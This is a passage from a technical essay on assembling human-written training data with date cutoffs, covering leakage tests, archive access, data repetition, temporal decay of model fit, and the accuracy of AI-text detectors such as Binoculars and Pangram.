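The right-hand column looks close to perfect, but these models also know little about the events they should know. The best TypewriterLM on the strict score answered 6.2% of the earlier questions correctly, so it would probably have missed most later events even if the corpus had covered them thoroughly. It makes more sense to compare the two columns. On the strict score, this model recalled later events between 1% and 2% as often as earlier ones, and on the relaxed score about 3% as often. (The strict figure rests on roughly one correct answer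 out of 1,168, and some relaxed ones may be lucky guesses.)

The test can miss leakage. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on text from before 1931, has a strict leakage score of zero. Yet Luo and colleagues report that it can identify the US president in 1936, and that in a previous run it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

Researchers can also measure how well a model predicts later material. Words from after 1918 were much harder for Kocur's largest model to predict than words from the period, a gap that two modern Polish models didn't show. This is good evidence that most of the training text is old. But a model can predict later material poorly on average and still have learned a few facts about the later world, so Luo and colleagues don't treat poor prediction as sufficient either.

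For a human-only dataset, this kind of probe is most useful for finding faults in the pipeline, as it did with the serials. It won't detect a few thousand AI-written product descriptions that mention no dateable event.

### Whether the archives will last

These checks depend on archives that hold copies from before the cutoff, and no archive holds everything. Graham (2026), who directs the Wayback Machine, writes in *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine* that it holds more than a trillion pages. He cites a 2024 Pew study which found that about a quarter of the pages it sampled from the previous decade had disappeared. He adds that the Wayback Machine had rescued roughly 15% of those lost pages, which would leave most of them without a copy there.

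News publishers have begun to stop the Internet Archive from making new captures of their sites. In Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access to* (2026), reporters counted 382 news sites whose crawler instructions block at least one bot linked to the Internet Archive, up from 241 in January. Some of the increase may have come from checking more sites and more bots. The Internet Archive also says it doesn't use one of the bots they counted. The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles through the archive, although none has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened.

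Captures from 2021 survive a block imposed in 2026, so the block does little damage to an archive with an early cutoff. But it hurts builders who want trustworthy dates for newer text, and anyone who later needs to prove what a news site published in 2026.

Downloading old captures in bulk is also difficult. The Internet Archive limits mass downloads, and its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. It acknowledged in *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (September 2026) that its defences against heavy automated traffic sometimes block real people too. The Wayback Machine is therefore better suited to checking a sample of pages than to supplying a training set.

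Common Crawl offers bulk downloads, but publishers want it to delete what it already holds. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that the News/Media Alliance, a trade body, wrote to Common Crawl in April 2026 about 20 publishers that had opted out. By June another trade body, Digital Content Next, had sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting the group's members' protected articles and remove those already in its datasets (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

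It's unclear how much Common Crawl has removed. According to PPC Land, some publishers said they had asked for removals more than two and a half years earlier without result. Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training* reports a complaint in the second letter that Common Crawl had sometimes told publishers it was complying and later cited technical obstacles. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, had earlier denied that it misled publishers, and PPC Land quotes him as saying that it "communicates honestly" with those who contact it.

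Much of the old news text may therefore still be there, but Common Crawl's terms let it remove anything at any time, so two people who download the same 2021 crawl in different years could get different collections. An auditor could use a manifest with hashes to see which records had gone and to confirm that a copy from somewhere else is the same text.

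## What stopping at the cutoff costs in size and recency

A date filter removes everything written after the cutoff, which makes the archive smaller and leaves a model trained on it without information about later years. The smaller size is easier to tolerate, because training can pass over the same text several times, but repetition can't add information about events after the cutoff.

### How much text an archive can hold

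In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and that Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion. They judged that training can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. After allowing for that and for several passes over the same text, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens of public human text.

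Much of that stock is out of a date filter's reach, since the filter can admit only text that an archive copied before the cutoff. The Common Crawl figure is a better starting point, and it shrinks quickly once someone cleans the text. The AI company Reflection describes the process in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and other providers, and removed exact duplicates. Leaving aside general pages in languages other than English, this is what remained after each later step:

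| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicates removed | 111.0 trillion |
| Near-duplicates removed | 52.7 trillion |
| Rule-based filters applied | 19.5 trillion |
| Quality classifiers applied | 9.7 trillion |

Adding other languages, source code and other material brought Beam's final mixture to 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, an average of 1.73 passes over the mixture.

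The report doesn't break the text down by year, so the share from before 2022 is a rough guess. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl's statistics for the claim that web data grows roughly linearly. If that held from 2013 to mid-2026, crawls through 2021 would supply about two-thirds of the text, or around 9 trillion of Beam's 13.7 trillion tokens. The guess could be too low, because later crawls repeat many pages from earlier ones, or too high, because the average page has been getting longer.

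For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, which collects developers' own statements, lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Other recent runs are smaller, with 17 trillion in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3* (2026). These totals can include repeated and synthetic text, and the amount of text per token varies a little. Motif's tokenizer packs more text into each token, so its 12.5 trillion would be over 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers. Some of the largest developers publish no figure.

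An archive that ends in 2021 probably has less distinct text than the biggest training runs use. Whether that makes it too small depends on how much a model learns from repeated tokens.

### How often to repeat it

The standard account comes from a 2023 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains it, each further pass contributes less than the one before, approximately as in a geometric series. If each pass is worth a fraction *r* of the previous one, then *K* passes over *U* distinct tokens are worth

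effective data = *U* × (1 − *r*ᴷ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

However large *K* gets, this can't exceed *U* ÷ (1 − *r*). Villalobos and colleagues report that Muennighoff's team put the ceiling at between 3 and 15 times the distinct text. The formula then gives these values, as multiples of a single pass:

| Passes | If the ceiling is 3 | If the ceiling is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
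| 40 | 3.0 | 14.1 |

Four passes over the data are worthwhile under either ceiling. Ten are a good use of computing power only if the true ceiling is well above 3, and forty are hard to justify whatever the ceiling is. Villalobos and colleagues note that developers typically use between one and four passes, and they put the practical gain at no more than 5 times.

Four passes over 9 trillion tokens would be worth 22 to 33 trillion fresh ones. By a common rule of thumb, a dense model needs about 20 tokens per parameter, so that would be enough for more than a trillion parameters. Matching Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens would take 2.6 passes instead of 1.7, and by the formula behind the four-pass estimate, the loss in effective data would be 3% to 15%. That would be a real loss, but a large model would still be feasible.

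Reflection also chose to repeat some of its text even though it had more available. It sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of those up to about twice. This schedule was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than sampling the nine tiers evenly. A builder with a fixed archive can do the same, and can also recover text by filtering more carefully. In a test, a standard set of web filters removed 80% to 88% of Reflection's technical pages. Reflection would have lost 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of its distinct text, by using those filters.

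Some evidence suggests that a large archive tolerates more repetition than a small one. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) describes training language models for 100 passes over datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. The larger the dataset, the more passes it took before repeated text became clearly less useful than fresh text. This is encouraging for someone with trillions of tokens, but that is thousands of times more than the experiment used.

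Size becomes a serious problem when the archive has to cover one language, period or specialised field. TypewriterLM, the model from 1913, had only 54 billion training tokens and went through them 2.59 times. Luo and colleagues report that it scored below the much smaller GPT-2 XL on three modern benchmarks, though one of the gaps was not statistically significant. The modern questions are no doubt part of the reason. Small sources inside a large archive have the same weakness. Even if the whole archive averages 2.6 passes, a builder who wants Polish medical text to make up a reasonable share of the training run might have to repeat it fifty times.

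The archive also stays the same size while computing power grows. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown by about 2.4 times a year. If training runs grew at that rate for two years from Beam's size, a builder with 9 trillion tokens would need about 15 passes over them to match. Growth in the published figures seems to have slowed since then. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, Qwen3 used 36 trillion in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 models used slightly fewer than Qwen3 in 2026.

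### How a model's fit decays

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers had already measured how language models perform on text newer than their training data. According to *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that a model predicts text less well the further that text lies beyond its training period. In 2022 Luu and colleagues studied the problem in science, news, reviews and tweets, using 695,000 articles divided into four to seven periods. These early studies used particular kinds of text rather than the general web text on which developers train large models.

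In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) divided Common Crawl into 114 releases, from May 2013 to July 2024, and tested many ways of updating a model as new releases came out. For comparison, they also trained seven 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, with cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on everything released up to its cutoff. These seven models are close to what a date filter produces.

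Li and colleagues measured fit by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table compares the models in the series with the last one, which was trained on text up to July 2024. The percentages are converted from their logarithmic scale.

| Test text | Perplexity on text from before the cutoff | Perplexity on text from after the cutoff |
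|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | 4% higher | 22% higher |
| General web pages | About the same | 18% higher |
| Stack Overflow answers | 1% higher | 16% higher |
| News sites | 1% lower | 11% higher |
| Wikipedia, names in changed passages | 1% higher | 8% higher |
| Wikipedia, names in unchanged passages | 1% higher | 6% higher |
| NumPy documentation | 1% higher | 2% higher |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | 2% lower | 2% lower |

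The middle column shows that the older models predict old text about as well as the newest one does, so the decay in the right-hand column comes mostly from the passage of time. The time gaps behind these averages range from weeks to more than a decade and probably average four or five years.

The effect of a model's cutoff depends on the subject, even within software. PyTorch, a machine learning library, dates from 2016 and changes quickly. Some of the seven models have cutoffs before it existed, which may inflate its figure. For NumPy, a numerical library that Li and colleagues date to 1995, an old model predicts newer documentation almost as well as a new model does. In mathematics, the older models did slightly better, and Li and colleagues found that crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful, so someone building a mathematics tutor may lose nothing by stopping in 2021.

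General ability also seems to depend little on recent text. In tests by Li and colleagues, a model trained only on the May 2013 crawl averaged 48.5% accuracy over 22 tasks of general knowledge and language understanding. The model trained on all the crawls up to July 2024 averaged 50.6%, with about twice as many training tokens.

The 18% for general web pages probably overstates what someone building a dataset of human text loses. Some of it comes from changes in page formatting, and a little from AI text in the 2023 and 2024 crawls, which a model of human writing should predict badly. The two Wikipedia rows suggest the same, since most of the decay there also appears in passages that hadn't changed.

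An average like this can understate the loss on a single question, though. A model whose training data ends before an election can predict nearly every word of a news story about it and still get the winner's name wrong, just as fluently as if it were right. The same goes for changes in norms and opinions, which Li and colleagues didn't measure. Asked to simulate a survey respondent, a model whose data ends in 2021 gives an answer someone might have given in 2021, and nothing in the wording shows that it is out of date.

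### The last months before the cutoff

A model tends to know less about the period just before its cutoff, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. Li and colleagues found that a model's score on a given month's Wikipedia often peaked when its training data extended years past that month. An archive that closes at the end of 2021 will therefore hold plenty about 2018 but relatively little about 2021.

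Collections can also end earlier than intended. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training corpus of OLMo-2, an open model, for documents from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The latest ones they found were dated 2 November 2022, a year before the developers' stated cutoff.

Builders who test their own model for missing knowledge get a better baseline from a model with an even earlier cutoff than from chance. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US economic growth had been above 2% in particular quarters, giving them only the date. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It can't have known the answers, but general associations with dates were enough to beat chance. A model with a 2021 cutoff that scores 0.6 on questions about 2025 may likewise know nothing about that year.

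### Remedy: looking documents up

The least invasive remedy is retrieval, which puts recent documents into the prompt without changing the model. If someone asks about PyTorch, the system fetches the current documentation and the model continues from there. The model is not trained on the new text, so what it learned to imitate stays the same. A builder who finds a bad source can stop using it the same day, without the retraining that a bad source in the training data may require.

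AI text can still enter through the prompt, as it did in the *RAG Collapse* study. A next-word predictor tends to continue in the style of its prompt, so a model trained only on human text may well continue a chatbot's article in the chatbot's style.

If Hubinger and colleagues are right that a predictor treats its prompt as evidence about where a text comes from, a page that mentions 2026 also suggests that the continuation was written in 2026. A model whose archive ends in 2021 was trained on no such text and has to extrapolate. Its archive contains people's expectations about future AI, so it could continue the page as if an AI had written it. The strength of this effect in practice is unclear, but it is a reason to give the model a short extract with the needed facts instead of a whole dated page.

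Retrieval mostly changes the information available to the model during a single prompt. It should work well for facts and software documentation, where the model can copy the answer from the retrieved text. It will help much less with vocabulary and style, because a few pages can't show how millions of people now write.

### Remedy: a small dated supplement

A builder can instead add a limited amount of new text to the training data and store the capture date with each document. The new text might consist of software documentation, official reports and news from selected publishers.

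Let *w* be the supplement's share of the training data and *q* the share of AI text within it. The overall contamination it adds is

*c* = *w* × *q*

If the supplement is 1% of the data and a quarter of it is AI text, it adds only 0.25% AI text overall, but the share is much higher for the prompts the supplement is meant to serve. Suppose a product came out in 2025. Every training text about it comes from the supplement, so the imitation target for a prompt about that product is about 25% AI text, and it would still be about 25% if the supplement were a tenth of the size. Shrinking the supplement therefore protects only the old topics, and protecting the new ones requires a supplement with a smaller share of AI text.

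This makes the choice of sources more important than the amount. Government and university sites, where AI text spread more slowly, are a reasonable place to start. Text with verified human authorship would be better still, but it is slow to produce. Typing a billion tokens at 40 words a minute would take one person about 42,000 eight-hour days.

A supplement changes both what the model learns and whom it imitates, but the effect varies by subject. On subjects people wrote about before the cutoff, the model still mostly imitates the older authors. On new subjects it imitates whoever wrote the supplement, so a model given a supplement of press releases will describe 2025 as a press officer would.

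The smallest supplement that would still work is unknown. Li and colleagues' best-fitting updates used about 2.9 billion tokens from each new crawl to train a 3-billion-parameter model. At one update a month, four years of updates would total about 140 billion tokens, which is not small for a model of that size. But their updates were general web text, and a builder who mainly wants new facts could presumably choose text with more facts per token.

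### Remedy: continued training

The most thorough remedy is to resume training on new text as it appears, but the model may forget what it learned earlier. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model that trained only on each new crawl did well on current web text, but its perplexity on older crawls averaged about 9% higher than the July 2024 model's.

The best overall method drew half of each update's training data from the new crawl and spread the other half across all the earlier ones, a technique called replay, while lowering the learning rate from one update to the next. It removed almost all the forgetting on general web text and roughly matched retraining from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

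Replay also slows the learning of fast-changing subjects. On current PyTorch documentation, the model without replay matched the July 2024 model, while the one with replay and falling learning rates had about 7% higher perplexity. On the mathematics forum, the model with replay had the lower perplexity. No method that Li and colleagues tried beat retraining on every test.

Of the remedies, continued training lets the most AI text into a human-only dataset. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of pages contained some AI text by August 2026. If AI text made up the same share of the tokens, an update that was half new crawl would be at least 12% AI text, and an update without replay would be 24%. Continued training also makes the model write more like recent writers, on old subjects as well as new ones. Its recipes, for example, would read more like the ones that people and chatbots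 wrote in 2026.

Replaying the old archive dilutes this but doesn't undo it. The builder should at least save the original weights before the update, so that the human-only model is still available if the update goes wrong.

### A worked case: December 2026

Suppose a builder wants a model for use in December 2026 and has an archive that ends in November 2022. By the same rough method as before, the archive would hold a little under 10 trillion of Beam's 13.7 trillion tokens. Matching Beam's training run would take about 2.4 passes, so size is not the main worry. The gap in time is four years and a month, and the model would lack:

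- **Events.** It has no record of Finland joining NATO in 2023 or of who won at the 2024 Olympics, and it knows 2022 less well than 2019.
- **Chatbots.** It has never met ChatGPT, so it can't imitate how people now talk about AI or how they write when they assume that a reader might be using it.
- **Software.** It knows neither PyTorch 2 nor NumPy 2, and some of the code it writes will fail on current versions.
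- **Present language and opinion.** It writes like people in the years up to 2022 and gives their views.

If the decay since 2022 resembles what Li and colleagues measured, the model's perplexity on general web text from 2026 would be perhaps 15% to 20% higher than an up-to-date model's, and hardly any higher on mathematics. The gap may be wider on unfiltered pages because AI text has spread so much since the end of their data. To measure the loss that matters here, the builder should test on recent text known to be human.

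| | Looking documents up | Small dated supplement | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events since 2022 | Restored for one prompt at a time | Restored where the supplement covers them | Largely restored, with the latest months thin |
| New software versions | Restored if the documentation is in the prompt | Probably restored, given enough examples | Restored, more slowly with replay |
| Language and opinion | Hardly restored | Partly restored, with the supplement's bias | Restored, along with chatbot habits |
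| Where AI text gets in | The prompt | Mainly prompts on recent subjects | Every subject |
| Whom the model imitates | The same people, unless the prompt pulls it elsewhere | Recent writers on recent subjects | Recent writers throughout |

The right choice depends on what the model is for. If the builder wants to study how people argued before chatbots, the gap does no harm and needs no remedy. A coding tool or a question-answering system mostly needs facts, so letting it look them up in a vetted collection should restore most of what is missing while keeping the training data human. If users constantly ask the same software questions, official documentation is worth adding as a supplement, provided the builder accepts that some of it may be AI-written.

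Keeping training data human is hard for a model that has to write and answer like people in December 2026. The model needs a large amount of their recent writing, and the date on a page no longer shows whether a person wrote it.

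## Screening newer text: how detectors work and how often they err

A newer text's date is not evidence that a human wrote it, so a builder has to judge the text by its wording. A detector gives each text a score, and the builder discards every text whose score falls on the AI side of a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of AI text that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of AI text that it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is the share of human text that it flags as AI.

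### Learning from labelled examples: EditLens

Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, describe how they built one at Pangram, which has released a small version that anyone can run. The steps were:

1. Collect human texts from before 2022. They used product reviews, short stories from Reddit, news articles and educational web pages.
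2. Have GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write an AI counterpart to each human text, and also revise human texts according to one of 303 editing instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes".
3. Measure how far each revision moved from its original. One method turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and takes the distance between them. Another counts how many phrases in the revision have a close match in the original.
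4. Fine-tune a language model to predict that distance from the revised text alone, because a detector never gets to see the original.

The result is a score from 0 (untouched human text) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The training set had 60,000 examples, and the whole dataset cost about $530 to make. On test texts of the same kinds, the best version, with 24 billion parameters, correctly distinguished human text from text with any AI involvement 94.0% of the time. The open version that other researchers have tested on the web has 3 billion parameters.

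A classifier like this may do worse on a language, type of page or AI model that its training examples didn't cover.

### Comparing two kinds of surprise: Binoculars

The other main design needs no labelled examples. A language model tends to write words that language models consider likely, so text that a model finds unsurprising may be AI text. The usual measure is log-perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens, where *p*₁(*xᵢ*) is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next,

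log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σᵢ log *p*₁(*xᵢ*)

Log-perplexity alone is unreliable because the detector doesn't see the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. Without the prompt, "capybara" next to "astrophysicist" is very unlikely, and the text got a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text.

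Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by working out how surprising a machine's own choice of words would have been in the same place. It runs two closely related models over the text and averages how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*₁(*v*) log *p*₂(*v*)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

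Human text averages a Binoculars score of about 1, and anything below 0.901 counts as AI. The capybara text scored 0.73, which implies a denominator, or expected level of surprise, of about 3.0. The text was less surprising than would be expected from a machine writing on such an odd subject, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as AI.

Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of the AI samples in their tests of news, stories and student essays, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. However, much of the AI text in languages that are rare on the web passed as human. Human text that a model has memorised can also look machine-written to the detector. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of the 11 famous texts they tried fell on the AI side of the threshold. They note that this would be undesirable when cleaning a training corpus. Licences, scripture and standard legal notices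 could presumably be misclassified too.

### Setting the threshold

A stricter threshold flags less human text and misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured this for several detectors on 1,992 human passages and the same number from each of four AI models. All the scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher meaning more likely AI. These are their results for text by Claude Opus 4:

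| Detector | Threshold | Human text flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.2% |
| Pangram | 0.5 | 0% | 2.2% |
| Pangram | 0.9 | 0% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.1 | 0.71% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.9 | 0.71% | 3.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1 | 0.27% | 29.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.5 | 0.11% | 37.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.9 | 0.11% | 42.4% |

Much of Originality.ai's poor performance here comes from how its scores are scaled. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre, the detector missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any genre. For novels, that threshold was 0.0032. So a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance that AI wrote the text, and the same score means different things on different detectors. The tuned results overstate accuracy, because the researchers picked each threshold using the correct labels for the same texts they were testing.

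They suggest that users instead choose an acceptable false positive rate and set each detector's threshold to meet it. A school might allow almost no false positives, since each one means wrongly accusing a student. A dataset builder loses only a page each time, and can accept a higher rate as long as the lost pages aren't mostly of one kind.

### Early failures

Detectors deserved their poor reputation in 2023. OpenAI released a classifier that January and reported that it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The company withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy.

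The same year, Liang and colleagues tested detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam. Hans and colleagues report that commercial detectors marked 48% to 76% of them as AI-written. A likely reason is that learners use common words and simple constructions, which have low perplexity. Binoculars seems to avoid most of these errors. On essays from a forum for English learners, it was right 99.67% of the time, and correcting the grammar made no difference. But these weren't the TOEFL essays, so the comparison is indirect.

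Some old detectors are still in circulation. Jabarian and Imas tested an open classifier trained on GPT-2 output, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-generated. An auditor who reads that a dataset has "passed an AI detector" therefore needs to know which detector was used.

### A ceiling on any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that better engineering can fix this only up to a point. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the share of AI text and the share of human text that falls in the set. It is 0 if the two are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap.

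The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so at any threshold

sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Researchers often summarise a detector over all thresholds by its AUROC, the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve of sensitivity against false-positive rate. Since that curve can't rise above the limit just given, or above 1, the area can't exceed

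AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, but the same detector could catch at most 51% of AI text at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest sensitivity at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The bound is correct, but it doesn't establish how large TV is for real text. A detector's test results give a minimum. If Binoculars catches 90% of the AI text in a test with almost no false positives, TV is at least about 0.9 for those texts. Hans and colleagues take such results as evidence that current models still imitate human writing imperfectly.

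TV also depends on the texts being compared. It is probably smaller between AI and human abstracts in one field of science than between chatbot answers and everything people write. An imitation learner is trained to reduce the TV between its output and the human text it learns from. If the two matched exactly, nobody could tell them apart, and the output would pass through the next builder's filter.

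### Judging a whole source at once

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is even slightly above zero, enough independent texts from one source will show whether the source is a person or a machine.

A detector that is nearly useless on a single text can still help screen whole sources. For example, a detector might flag 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones. The builder could run it on 100 texts from each source and reject the source if it flags more than half of them. If the errors are independent, this wrongly rejects about 2% of human sources and misses about 3% of AI ones. With 400 texts from each source, both error rates fall below 1 in 10,000.

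On the web, it is natural to pool pages by site, but a detector's errors on pages from the same site aren't independent. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster within web domains, which suggests that the detector is reacting to site templates. A template that triggers the detector on one page will probably trigger it on the site's other pages too.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If errors on the same site have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* pages carry as much information as

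*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Visokay and colleagues don't report *ρ*. If it were 0.1, then 100 pages would be worth about 9, and no number of pages could be worth more than 10. The bad detector would then wrongly reject roughly a quarter of human sites, and checking 10,000 pages per site would hardly improve on that.

Pooling has other problems on the web. A site may publish human and AI text side by side, and most sites are small. Visokay and colleagues report a median of 9 to 28 pages per domain in the two least connected tiers of the web, which hold 99% of domains.

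The reply is still useful for a source with a lot of plain text, such as one prolific author. For a site, the builder can also run the detector on captures from before 2022. If it flags a third of the pages both then and now, the template is the likely cause. If the rate has risen from 2% to a third and the design hasn't changed, AI text is a much better explanation.

### What recent benchmarks find

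Jabarian and Imas used human passages from before 2020 in six genres. With thresholds tuned for each genre, Pangram flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the passages by any AI model. GPTZero flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. Both did worse on passages under 50 words. GPTZero missed up to 20% of restaurant reviews that short, and Pangram missed up to 7%, though these samples were small.

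The benchmark is easier than it looks. About half of its human passages are excerpts from novels, and some of the old novels had no full stops in the dataset. As a result, the human excerpts got an average reading grade of 44.8, compared with 8 to 10 for the AI versions. A detector could do well on these excerpts without using many features specific to AI writing.

A 2026 test by Epoch AI used newer models and a harder task. The human text was 495 passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known writers and split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote on matching topics, once from a plain prompt and once in imitation of a particular author.

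| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitating a scientific author, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Even with zero flags in 495 passages, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6%. If passages by the same author tend to be flagged or cleared together, it could be as high as 3%, because there were only 99 authors. Of Originality.ai's 19 false positives, 16 were fiction.

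The imitation results are consistent with the bound. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, so AI text has less room to differ from human text. In the worst case, Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages. The sample is very small, but the other two models' scientific passages were also harder to catch than their fiction. A detector used to screen recent papers will probably miss more AI text than its headline figure implies, at least if writers ask for AI text in their own style.

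A builder can catch some of the missed AI text by treating a "Mixed" verdict as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return this verdict, which Epoch AI counted as a miss because none of the passages mixed human and AI writing. Counting it as a flag cuts the miss rate on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. This added no false positives on the human passages, since neither detector labeled any of them "Mixed".

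More generally, rewriting AI text lowers the chance that a detector will catch it, by an amount that varies greatly between detectors.

Developers report even better figures for their newest products. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures presumably come from different tests, because a detector with those error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the same texts.

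### Old web pages as a test of false positives

Builders screen web pages rather than neat passages by well-known authors, and nobody has a list of which pages people wrote. Visokay and colleagues measured false positives without such a list by running their detectors on the control crawls from before 2022 and counting every flag as an error.

They set the thresholds beforehand so that each detector would flag 1% of human text. For English, they used human texts from the EditLens validation data for this. On the old web pages, both detectors exceeded that rate:

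| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| – .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| – .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| – .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| – 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| – 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| – most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

A builder who relied on open Pangram at the 1% setting would discard more than a quarter of the human pages that mix English with another language. These losses also change which human writing is left to imitate, because open Pangram removes long pages and pages from prominent sites more often than others, while Binoculars removes short pages more often.

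For sensitivity there is no such control, because nobody has a large sample of recent web pages known to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues had to rely on labelled test sets. Besides RAID, these included AITDNA, which has 258 essays and scientific texts that people wrote together with current models. (Pangram 4's figure for AITDNA is worked out from the overlap counts in the study.)

| AI text caught | Open Pangram | Binoculars | Pangram 4 |
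|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 72% | 73% | 87% |
| Text in eight languages other than English | 36% | 15% | 71% |
| AITDNA, co-written | 94% | 34% | 93% |

Open Pangram would therefore let through nearly two-thirds of AI text in other languages. That average is a poor guide to any one language, since the set leaves out French, Spanish and Japanese, among others.

Using both open detectors helps with false positives. On the old English and bilingual pages, their errors were almost perfectly independent, and the counts that Visokay and colleagues publish give these rates:

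| A page is discarded if | Old human pages lost | RAID texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram flags it | 10.4% | 72% |
| Binoculars flags it | 3.0% | 73% |
| Both flag it | 0.3% | 58% |
| Either flags it | 13.0% | 87% |

I would be careful about requiring both flags, even though it cuts the losses by a factor of ten or more and gives up only about 15 points of sensitivity. The model that Visokay and colleagues fitted to the actual web pages implies that Binoculars flags AI pages hardly more often than human ones. If so, requiring its agreement would let almost all AI pages through. The estimate depends heavily on open Pangram, so it may be too pessimistic, but it is far below the 90% that Binoculars caught in its developers' own tests.

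### Why the web is harder than the benchmarks

Much of the difference comes from what the pages contain. Epoch AI removed titles and headings from its passages so that detectors would score only the prose. Text extracted from web pages still contains product lists, opening hours and repeated notices, which benchmarks rarely include. False positives also cluster by site, which suggests that layout matters.

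For the same reason, the 1% setting didn't carry over. A threshold that suits reviews, stories and news articles may not suit hotel booking pages. Bilingual pages are probably an extreme case. Common Crawl's language labels can reflect a menu or a footer, so a page labelled bilingual may be a Japanese shop with English buttons. Visokay and colleagues ran all such pages through the English version of the test.

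Some benchmark scores are also too high because the detector was trained on similar text. Open Pangram was trained on texts from the EditLens collection and was nearly perfect on other texts from that collection used for testing. When Visokay and colleagues excluded those test texts, Open Pangram's average sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text fell from 90% to 73%.

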